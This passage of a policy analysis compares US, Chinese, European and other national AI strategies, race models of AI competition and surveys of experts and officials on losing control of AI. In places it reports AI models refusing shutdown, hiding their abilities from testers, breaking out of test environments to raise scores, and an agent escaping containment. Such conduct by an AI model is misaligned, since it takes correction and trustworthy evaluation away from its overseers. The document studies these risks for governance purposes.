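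Liu does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI available to everyone. He compared Anthropic controlling it permanently to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He expects AI to match his own specialist skills within a year, but sees no point in slowing down, because other companies would carry on. So he keeps working at DeepSeek, which releases its models openly.

The Allies feared a German bomb and raced to build one first, and the US commission's proposal for AGI uses the Manhattan Project as its model. If two sides each see the other as the potential tyrant, both can use this history to justify a race.

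Liu's post is one employee's opinion, and DeepSeek has neither endorsed it nor asked him to remove it. But it went viral, and comments on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly supportive. Several Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered it sympathetically. Some commenters dismissed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's warnings about AI risk as alarmism. Zhang thinks that many Chinese observers look for a coordinated plot against China and miss how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs. If so, an American company that calls for a slowdown may only convince them that it wants to protect its lead.

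Liu's remedy is also what some Americans fear. Raleigh (2026) argues in the opinion piece *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse* that cheap Chinese models will make other countries dependent on China and spread its censorship. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* gives some reason to doubt the point about censorship. One of DeepSeek's models claimed that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China, but a model others built from it acknowledged the evidence. This doesn't address the worry about dependence, or the separate worry that nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

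### Countries that depend on both powers

Countries with no leading AI companies may fear dependence on both the United States and China. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, observes that much of the world has relied almost entirely on search engines such as Google for information, and that AI companies could take their place. It also discusses the arrival of Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The report focuses on influence over what people believe and says little directly about superintelligence, but the dependence it describes would matter even more if the technology became decisive.

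If the two powers agreed to confine advanced AI to their own guarded laboratories, they might prevent AI systems from seizing power but leave every other country permanently reliant on two suppliers. Trade restrictions could push those countries into the agreement, but only by exploiting the dependence they wanted to escape. Some might therefore prefer open models, even if they took the risk of losing control of AI seriously.

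### Decisive advantage and preventive attack

The highest values of W come from the belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as the ability to get one's way "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. It calls the worst use of this advantage "trampling", which means destroying another country as a state. It distinguishes trampling from existential risk from AI in the usual sense, a threat to humanity as a whole.

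Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would not wait for a rival to gain such an advantage. As Mazarr explains in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they reason that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it. States will therefore sabotage any project that comes too close to building one, by secretly interfering with training or physically attacking data centres, and the prospect of sabotage will deter them all from trying to build one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

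States may not need to agree on what a takeover is if each would want to stop its rival's project whether it feared runaway AI or domination by the rival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that both fears could motivate sabotage. But the two fears lead to different policies once a project appears to be well controlled. A government that fears only runaway AI can leave such a project alone, and proof that the project is safe might reassure it. A government that fears domination has more reason to attack the project, because a rival could use an obedient superintelligence for conquest, so the same proof might alarm it.

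Mazarr also doubts that the threat of sabotage is credible. He argues that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory, that there is no obvious moment to attack, and that a state that reached superintelligence first could prevent an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. These are strong objections to MAIM as a way to keep the peace, but they offer less reassurance that a frightened government would not attack anyway.

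*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that a country would attack a rival over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it's hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that seems harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could also make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

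According to the paper, the same complacency may reduce the risk of preventive war but also lead states to underestimate the danger of rogue AI. Convincing governments that superintelligence is real could therefore make them more willing to agree to a joint pause, but also more willing to attack each other if no pause followed.

It is also unclear whether AI could provide a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest explain that the AI's owner would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could accept, which would be very hard against a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between a discovery and its practical use. If he is wrong about the pace, a sudden advantage becomes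 more plausible, but retaliation would still be a problem.

A government can race or attack because it believes in an advantage that doesn't exist. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It recommends making the American AI industry better able to survive an attack. Mazarr thinks neither Washington nor Beijing yet expects a sudden defeat. If that is true, there is still time to keep W low.

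### Promising not to dominate

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reassure its rivals by showing that it would not trample them even if it could. It could make public commitments, instruct its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty and restrict how officials use them. But they caution that AI may make the United States so powerful that breaking a promise would harm it far less than it would today. They add that the country's intentions may change, because new leaders take office or the existing ones come to enjoy their new power.

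However, rivals may not need complete reassurance, because they are unlikely to be sure that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States would abuse it. Suppose B's W is 2 if A would abuse a victory and 0.3 if it would not. If C is 1.5 and B puts the risk of catastrophe at 15%, B will join a pause as long as it thinks the chance of abuse is no more than about 66%. If B puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, that limit falls to about 10%. Modest reassurance is therefore enough for a government that is already worried about AI, but a sceptical government needs to trust its rival far more.

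Any reassurance to China would have to cover the Communist Party's position at home. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that if US leadership in AI looked like a threat to party rule, Beijing might cut corners on safety or even go to war. In April 2025, they did not think Beijing saw US leadership that way yet. Chen's article suggests that China's security ministry, at least, has since moved toward that view.

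### Whether extinction makes the differences irrelevant

Supporters of the shared-interest argument can reply that the possibility of extinction makes every other disagreement about takeover irrelevant, because no party or state would hold power if everyone were dead.

The reply is correct if a government considers extinction much worse than defeat and doesn't think the risk is tiny. In the extended model, a state joins a pause when catastrophe is at least 0.264/*q* times as bad as defeat, with both measured against a safe victory. A government that thinks catastrophe is 100 times as bad would join if it put the risk at about 0.26% or more. If catastrophe were certain, a state would pause even while its rival raced, since it could not win by racing.

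The reply is much weaker for a government that considers defeat as bad as extinction, like the United States in Katzke and Futerman's example. Some real governments may think this way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. A leader who expects to be imprisoned or executed after a defeat may personally have as much to lose from it as from extinction.

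The reply is also weaker when loss of control would stop short of extinction. If an AI system crippled the world's power grids, the damage might be terrible, but a government might still believe that foreign domination would be worse. And if people hand over decisions to AI gradually, extinction may never appear to be at stake in any single step.

Even governments that put survival first must agree on how to secure it. Roussel and colleagues explain stable outcomes with the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. States could face the same problem. One state might want a few licensed laboratories under American inspection, while another wants open research under an international agency. Either arrangement might be better for both than a race, but each would leave a different country exposed to the takeover it fears. Each state could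 therefore hold out for the arrangement it prefers while development continued.

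## What national AI strategies say about the danger

The strategies, orders and safety frameworks that governments publish show which dangers they are willing to name and what they plan to do about them. Governments don't publish the figures a race model needs, such as how likely they think a catastrophe is or how much worse it would be than losing the race.

The American answers in the table below come mostly from three documents. The first is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies. The second, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), sets the rules for testing new models. The third, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), sets the rules for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. President Trump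 signed the last two in June 2026.

China's answers come mostly from National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee, which sets cybersecurity standards, wrote the framework under the guidance of China's internet regulator. Quotations from the framework are translations. Governments seldom rank harms openly, so the column on the worst outcome is based partly on what each government emphasises.

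| | How serious is the danger? | Can AI be controlled? | What is the worst outcome? | What is the remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "novel national security risks" | Yes, with research; military AI must be "steerable, and controllable" | An adversary with better AI | A "decisive and enduring AI advantage", voluntary testing, export controls |
| China | "catastrophic risks", some to human survival | Yes, if rules keep up; AI must stay "under human control" | AI escaping control, but also being cut off from foreign technology | Innovation as "first priority", graded risks, a global organisation |
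| European Union | Loss of control is one of four systemic risks | Developers have to show that the risk is acceptable | Large-scale harm to health, safety or rights | Legal duties for developers |
| United Kingdom | Serious enough for the state to test models | An open research question | Attacks with AI-made weapons, or loss of control | Testing and research with developers |
| India | Real, but mostly manageable | Yes, with human oversight | Missing the benefits of AI | Cheap computing power, voluntary rules |
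| Brazil | Mostly social and economic | Not a central question | Dependence on foreign technology | Public investment in Brazilian AI |

None of these governments gives a probability of catastrophe, and none proposes a general halt to AI development.

### The United States: control as a condition of use

The US Action Plan begins with "a race to achieve global dominance", according to the excerpt in *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition from the US think tank CNAS. The White House is surprisingly frank about control, acknowledging that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output.

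The White House sees the unpredictability of AI systems as a reason to fund research into how models work and how to control them, because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and "other applications where lives are at stake". It treats control as an engineering problem and aims to use AI more once it is reliable. Someone worried about loss of control might instead see the unpredictability as a reason to wait.

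The White House plan lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons as dangers of frontier models. It describes the risks in American models as "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". Because it treats the danger mainly as a capable system in the wrong hands, the plan calls for testing American models, gathering intelligence on foreign ones and tightening export controls on chips. It also tells officials to explore location checks on advanced chips to make sure that none are in "countries of concern". Aarne and Petrie would use similar devices for a different purpose, to help rivals keep an agreement.

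Executive Order 14409 directs the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to create a licensing system. Earlier drafts had set the review period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks before he signed the order because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

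The order doesn't mention loss of control. Its test could still help prevent it, since a model that is good at hacking is also better at breaking out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agent did the following month. But the test measures what a model can do, not whether it will stay within its instructions. Similarly, the order's section on crime tells prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, but doesn't say what happens when an AI agent breaks in without anyone asking it to.

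The national security memorandum comes much closer to addressing loss of control. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Loss of control is almost exactly the absence of this ability. The White House is therefore asking the armed forces and intelligence agencies to guard against loss of control, although the memorandum doesn't use that phrase. The memorandum also makes research on controllability a priority. It covers only systems these agencies adopt, so a company's most capable unreleased model could fall outside it.

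The AISI finding that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor is a problem for this standard, because an agency can only correct what it notices. If the trend continues, the armed forces may have to choose between the most capable models and ones that meet their own definition of controllable. The memorandum tells them to adopt the most advanced models "without delay" but doesn't explain how they should make that choice.

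The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable military AI, or significantly modify it, without the government's knowledge and approval. A general who depends on a system in battle has good reason to want this. However, the developer's engineers probably understand the system best, and if people began to lose control of it, the engineers might need permission to intervene, which could slow the response. According to an analysis by CFR, a US foreign-policy think tank, the memorandum requires systems that the government can cut off as soon as they go wrong. Such a cutoff would solve the problem if officials noticed the failure in time.

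The White House promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". This refers to military and intelligence uses of AI, not specifically to superintelligence, but a Chinese planner could easily read it as a plan for permanent dominance. The memorandum also accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The White House plainly trusts American developers and commanders more than foreign ones, and that belief can make racing look like the safer choice.

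### A new name for AI

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed another executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to webindia123's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which quotes the order at length, the White House argued that today's systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence".

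The legal meaning has not changed. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

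The order is therefore poor evidence that Washington expects machines to surpass people soon, or that it fears this. It could still mislead foreign governments. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, quotes Trump calling the United States "the world leader in Super Intelligence". A foreign official who knows the technical meaning might conclude that the United States is close to building superintelligence, when Trump's term also covers ordinary chatbots. A shared glossary would be a simple way to keep such a mistake from starting an AI race.

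On the same day, the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI, with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed a separate White House accord. Mills reports that they promised internal controls on frontier models, independent assessments of those controls, and board-level oversight of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The accord is not legally enforceable, but it suggests that the administration wants some check on the companies, provided they agree to it.

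### China: innovation first, within limits

Chinese regulators have been more willing to describe AI escaping human control. In the first version of their framework, in September 2024, they wrote that they could not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with people for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes how version 2.0, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

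In Version 3.0, from September 2026, National Technical Committee 260 describes models that developers have already seen refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from testers, or break out of test environments and enter real systems to improve their scores. The committee says this behaviour calls into question whether people can control and interrupt AI, and whether safety tests can be trusted. In the preface, it also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that its pace and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control.

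The committee doesn't name the companies or countries behind these models. State media had blamed American developers, but the framework treats such behaviour as a property of advanced models in general, which is a better basis for cooperation. It is also even-handed about open and closed models. Outsiders can't easily check a closed model's safeguards, while users of an open model can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't fix every copy.

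Yet the framework also calls innovation and development the "first priority". The same sentence says that development and safety deserve equal weight, and that governance should begin and end with preventing risks. The most natural reading is that development is the goal and safety sets its limits. Under the framework, regulators should tolerate mistakes and let companies try new products under supervision, but act promptly when AI endangers the public, national security or human survival.

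The framework devotes a separate principle to loss of control, but it also includes it in a very long list of other risks. It sorts these risks into flaws in the technology, dangers in its use, and wider effects on society, with AI escaping human control as an extreme example of the wider effects. Illegal output, which in China can include political criticism, appears repeatedly among the flaws. The framework doesn't rank human survival above national security or social order, so it gives little idea of what Beijing would sacrifice for any of them.

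Under supply-chain risks, the committee also accuses certain countries of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut others off from chips and software. The US Action Plan describes denying adversaries computing power as a matter of national security. The committee's framework therefore treats a US security policy as a safety risk, and an agreement about runaway AI would not remove that conflict.

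The framework is not mandatory. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow. The rules for AI agents are firmer. According to The Straits Times, guidelines from May 2026 require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, and leave final decisions with users.

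China's broader plans focus on spreading AI. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan came out in July 2025, three days after the American Action Plan. Safety is one of its 13 points, alongside infrastructure, data, energy use and help for developing countries, and the plan calls for international cooperation on assessing risks. The five-year plan that China adopted in 2026 makes AI adoption one of its main development strategies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Local governments also offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent.

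A five-year plan has far more political weight than a standards committee's framework, so the plan's priorities are probably a better guide to what Chinese officials will do from day to day. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the prevailing view in Beijing is that AI is powerful but governable. That view is optimistic about control and not very different from Washington's.

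### Europe: duties for developers

The European Union deals with loss of control more directly than either power does. Its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and mentions deception, self-replication and resistance to changed goals as possible causes.

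Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and to go ahead with a model only if it stays within that level. This is closer to a rule for when to stop than anything in the American or Chinese documents. The code's weakness is that each company sets much of the standard it has to meet.

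The code also can't do much about a race between states. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European government could build such a system outside these rules, as could any other government. Most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese, and Meta refused to sign the code. The EU can withhold access to its large market, but that matters more to a company than to a government that expects AI to determine its security.

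Britain relies on testing. It founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name is closer to the language Washington uses, but the institute's researchers continued to study loss of control, and their 2026 findings on monitoring are among the more worrying official statements on the subject. The institute's mandate is to find out how serious the danger is, and it doesn't commit Britain to any particular answer.

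### India and Brazil: the danger of being left out

India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control as a risk of AI and recommend human oversight. But one of their seven guiding principles is "innovation over restraint", and the guidelines rely mostly on existing laws and voluntary measures. The government's largest commitment is the IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion. Much of this subsidises computing power for Indian researchers and start-ups.

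India's spending and its choice of principles suggest that it worries more about missing out on AI than about catastrophe, though the guidelines don't state this. This is understandable, since India can ease its shortage of chips but can't prevent loss of control in an American or Chinese laboratory by holding back its own companies.

Brazil's AI plan for 2024–2028 contains little about AI systems escaping human control. It proposes about 23 billion reais of investment, including a powerful supercomputer and language models trained on Brazilian data. The government presents this as a way to use AI for public services and to depend less on foreign technology.

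Both countries might accept an agreement that restricted advanced models to the leading powers in return for guaranteed access to safe systems. They would also lose less than the leading powers from a limit on only the most advanced models, because neither is close to building one.

### Differences of wording and real differences

Some of the differences between these documents come from language. Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so the change in the British institute's name would be barely noticeable in Chinese. An American who sees "AI safety" in an English version of a Chinese text may think of runaway AI when the author also means data leaks and political stability. American officials write about "controllability" and Chinese officials about "preventing loss of control", but in practice both want people to monitor AI systems and step in when something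 goes wrong. The same term can also have different meanings, as with "Super Intelligence", which Washington now uses for something much broader than the familiar sense.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI development. Beijing rejected the proposal. Amodei had also argued for export controls and for keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible, so Chinese critics saw a slowdown on his terms as a way to keep China behind. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted by The News International, still sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume.

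Washington and Beijing therefore disagree more about who makes AI dangerous and who should set the rules than about whether AI could escape control. The Action Plan tells American diplomats to "counter authoritarian influence" in international bodies, while the Chinese framework calls for a larger role for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Someone would have to host an inspection system, and each government has already objected in writing to the other's preferred host.

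The documents have also changed over time, and not always in the direction that political speeches would suggest.

| | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Under Biden, civilian testing and shared international norms | In 2025, fewer rules and a race to lead; in 2026, voluntary tests and controllable military AI |
| China | In 2024, AI seeking power as a future possibility | In 2026, models already evading tests and shutdown |
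| European Union | In 2021, a draft law without specific rules for general-purpose models | In 2025, loss of control as a risk that developers must assess |
| United Kingdom | In 2023, an institute for AI safety | Since 2025, an institute for AI security that still studies control |
| India | In 2018, a strategy about growth and inclusion | In 2025, guidelines that also mention loss of control |

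CFR points out that Biden's government tested frontier models through a civilian standards body, while the Trump administration is moving the testing of military AI inside the national security agencies. The move could make the tests more rigorous but will make their results harder to share with a rival. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* nevertheless describes the June 2026 documents as a turn towards caution after the deregulation of early 2025. In the same months, Chinese regulators were becoming more specific about dangerous AI agents. The two governments have moved closer on the narrow problem of agents that hack or disobey, for which they also have the most evidence.

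### How much such documents reveal

A national AI strategy reflects both what a government believes and what it wants other governments to believe. The Chinese framework has a full English version, so the committee clearly expected foreign readers. The framework's warnings about catastrophe may be sincere, but they also support China's case for a global organisation in which China would have a large role. The White House was writing partly for American companies and voters. Its fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with the president's partnership with industry. An official who privately feared a catastrophe would have had little reason to say so in such a text.

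The documents also differ in legal force. Trump's orders bind federal agencies, while the Chinese framework is advice from a technical committee. Comparing them directly makes China look more worried than it may be, while comparing the five-year plan with proposals in Congress would make it look less worried. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a House bill from July 2026, defines "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident. Some American lawmakers are therefore ready to recognize in law a danger that the president's June order left out.

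A leader may sign a document without sharing every concern in it. Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" in September 2026, three months after he signed a memorandum requiring controllable AI. His officials may be more worried than he is, or they may only want weapons that work reliably.

Much of the American policy is secret as well. The test for covered models is classified, and the June memorandum calls for a classified annex. A coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing models, which was also private at the time (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the framework reportedly limits employees' access to their own company's model during the review. That limit would be stricter than anything in the public order, and it would affect how companies use unreleased models internally,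 where a loss of control could go unnoticed for longest.

A strategy's failure to mention loss of control is therefore only weak evidence that the government doesn't believe in the risk, but a rival will probably draw conclusions from it anyway. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that the American government is worried enough to join a pause. Suppose it also thinks a worried government would mention loss of control in its strategy 60% of the time, and an unworried one 30% of the time. If the strategy doesn't mention it, China's estimate falls to 36%. A state with a C of 1.5 would pause at 30% or above, so China could still cooperate.

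If China thought that a worried government would mention the danger 80% of the time, the same silence would lower its estimate of the chance that Washington is worried to 22%, and it would race. The American government could be equally worried whichever assumption China made. Naming the danger publicly would have little downside for Washington, and it could matter a great deal to a rival close to the threshold between racing and holding back.

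A government might also mention loss of control without being worried about it, perhaps to gain influence over global rules. With the original figures, a mention would raise the estimate from 50% to 67%. If an unworried government would mention it half the time, the estimate would rise only to 55%. The US government has some reason to discount China's warnings in this way, since China has given up little by making them so far.

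A government would show more convincingly that it takes the danger seriously if it gave something up because of it. Trump's order is a small example of the opposite, since officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and the president hesitated even then. If Washington made that review compulsory, or Beijing delayed a leading Chinese model for failing a control test, the other side would learn more than from another framework.

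## What leaders and experts believe

A government's published strategy rarely shows how worried its leaders are, so researchers have collected public statements by officials and scientists and conducted surveys and interviews. Most of this evidence comes from the United States, and almost none from people who make decisions in Beijing.

### Public statements in both countries

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compared what prominent scientists, company heads and policymakers in the United States and China had said about the gravest dangers of AI. For China, they searched for the usual Chinese term for AGI and then related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", prioritizing officials and academics who advise officials. For the United States, they looked mainly at policymakers and congressional testimony.

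Experts in both countries had warned about AI escaping human control and about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems without human help. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that such an explosion would be catastrophic by default. Fang Bingxing, who directs a network security laboratory in Guangzhou, described AI that harms people to defend its own "right to survive". Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio gave US senators similar warnings in 2023. The main difference was that the Chinese sources also contained concerns about AI producing content that undermines the party.

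The comparison shows that this fear exists in both countries, but not how common it is. Wasil and Durgin included only statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they said they were not trying to describe the debate about whether those risks are plausible. Their search would have found concern in both countries even if 99% of the experts in one of them thought the danger was imaginary.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) has the same weakness. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on the danger of superintelligence, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it had no reason to include Chinese officials who dismiss the danger. The memo does quote more powerful people. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore.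 In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for constantly improving measures "to forestall loss of control".

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can measure how common a belief is among the people who answer. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers who had published in leading journals and conferences how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and is one of the few to compare regions.

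| Where respondents took their first degree | Median chance of extinction | Median chance of an "extremely good" outcome | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| North America | 5% | 10% | 5% |

People who had studied in Asia thought extinction was twice as likely, which would surprise an American who thinks of China as the careless side. But the gap disappears in the last column, which comes from a question about how good or bad human-level AI would be overall. Because the difference depends on the wording of the question, it is weak evidence that the regions disagree. "Asia" also includes India and Japan, and many people who studied in Asia now work for American companies, so the figures don't show what researchers in China think.

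Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about the method have made the survey seem less reliable than it is.

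In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*) asked researchers to describe in their own words the one thing that most worried them about AI, rather than to estimate probabilities. The most common worry was deliberate misuse by criminals and others, at 11%. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control. In the survey as a whole, 87% thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks.

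O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a correction to the attention existential risk receives, but their result is compatible with the earlier one. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Asking people what worries them most also doesn't measure how likely or how bad they think a catastrophe would be, which are the beliefs that affect a state's choice in the race models.

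The survey is also weak evidence of what researchers in China think. It was available only in English, and only 8% of the respondents who named a country worked there. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the concerns of men and women, and of people working in companies and universities, but did not compare countries. Fewer than 5% of the researchers they invited gave usable answers.

Interviews give a better idea of why researchers disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Interviewees at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to this automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers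 said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject. One interviewee said that an academic who raised it risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Interviewees who knew the Chinese AI community reported widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion. A professor from China said that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Several interviewees also described similar doubts in Europe, particularly in Germany and Britain. Field and colleagues call this evidence speculative because it rests on a handful of people describing their colleagues. If the interviewees are right, a few Silicon Valley companies are unusual in taking the idea seriously, and China and Europe have more in common than their politics would suggest.

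Concern also seems to rise with familiarity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, people who had thought a lot about extinction gave it a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Learning about the danger may worry people more, or worried people may read more about it. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will use it. A researcher's nationality should matter little to these questions, so American and Chinese researchers could in principle work on them together.

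### American national security officials

Researchers have studied policymakers much less. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials about uses such as self-driving cars and robotic surgery.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% were serving or former government employees, and the group included retired generals and former senior officials from the White House and the Pentagon. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

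The officials thought disaster was much less likely. About a quarter saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, while most of the others put it at a few per cent or less. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many of these officials therefore seem to expect AI to escape human control without killing millions of people. Two governments could agree that loss of control is likely but disagree about whether it would be catastrophic.

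The survey also included a question about how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. About a third of respondents said less than 1%, but 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more, and 24% were too unsure to name a limit. Of the 56 people who both estimated the risk and named a limit, 34 gave an estimate at or above their limit.

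These two answers are close to the ones that decide a state's choice in the race model. In that model, a state joins a pause if it perceives a risk greater than about a quarter of the highest risk it would accept to escape certain defeat. On that rough reading, all 34 would want their country to join a pause, and some of the other 22 might too. They would still need to believe that China would also pause. In the full survey, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the two countries, and only 7% expected AI to reduce it.

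When respondents ranked AI threats to US national security, 72% placed misuse by adversaries in their top three, compared with 39% for people gradually handing over control to AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 international experts ranked national security among the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risk over the next five years.

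The 111 practitioners are probably more worried than American officials in general. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited them through professional contacts, and more than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, supported the survey. However, the survey closed before OpenAI disclosed in late July that an agent had escaped containment, so the answers were not a reaction to that incident.

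### The range of views in the United States

President Trump, who called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax", is at one end of the range of American opinion. Pentagon officials acknowledge a control problem but consider delay worse. Their January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

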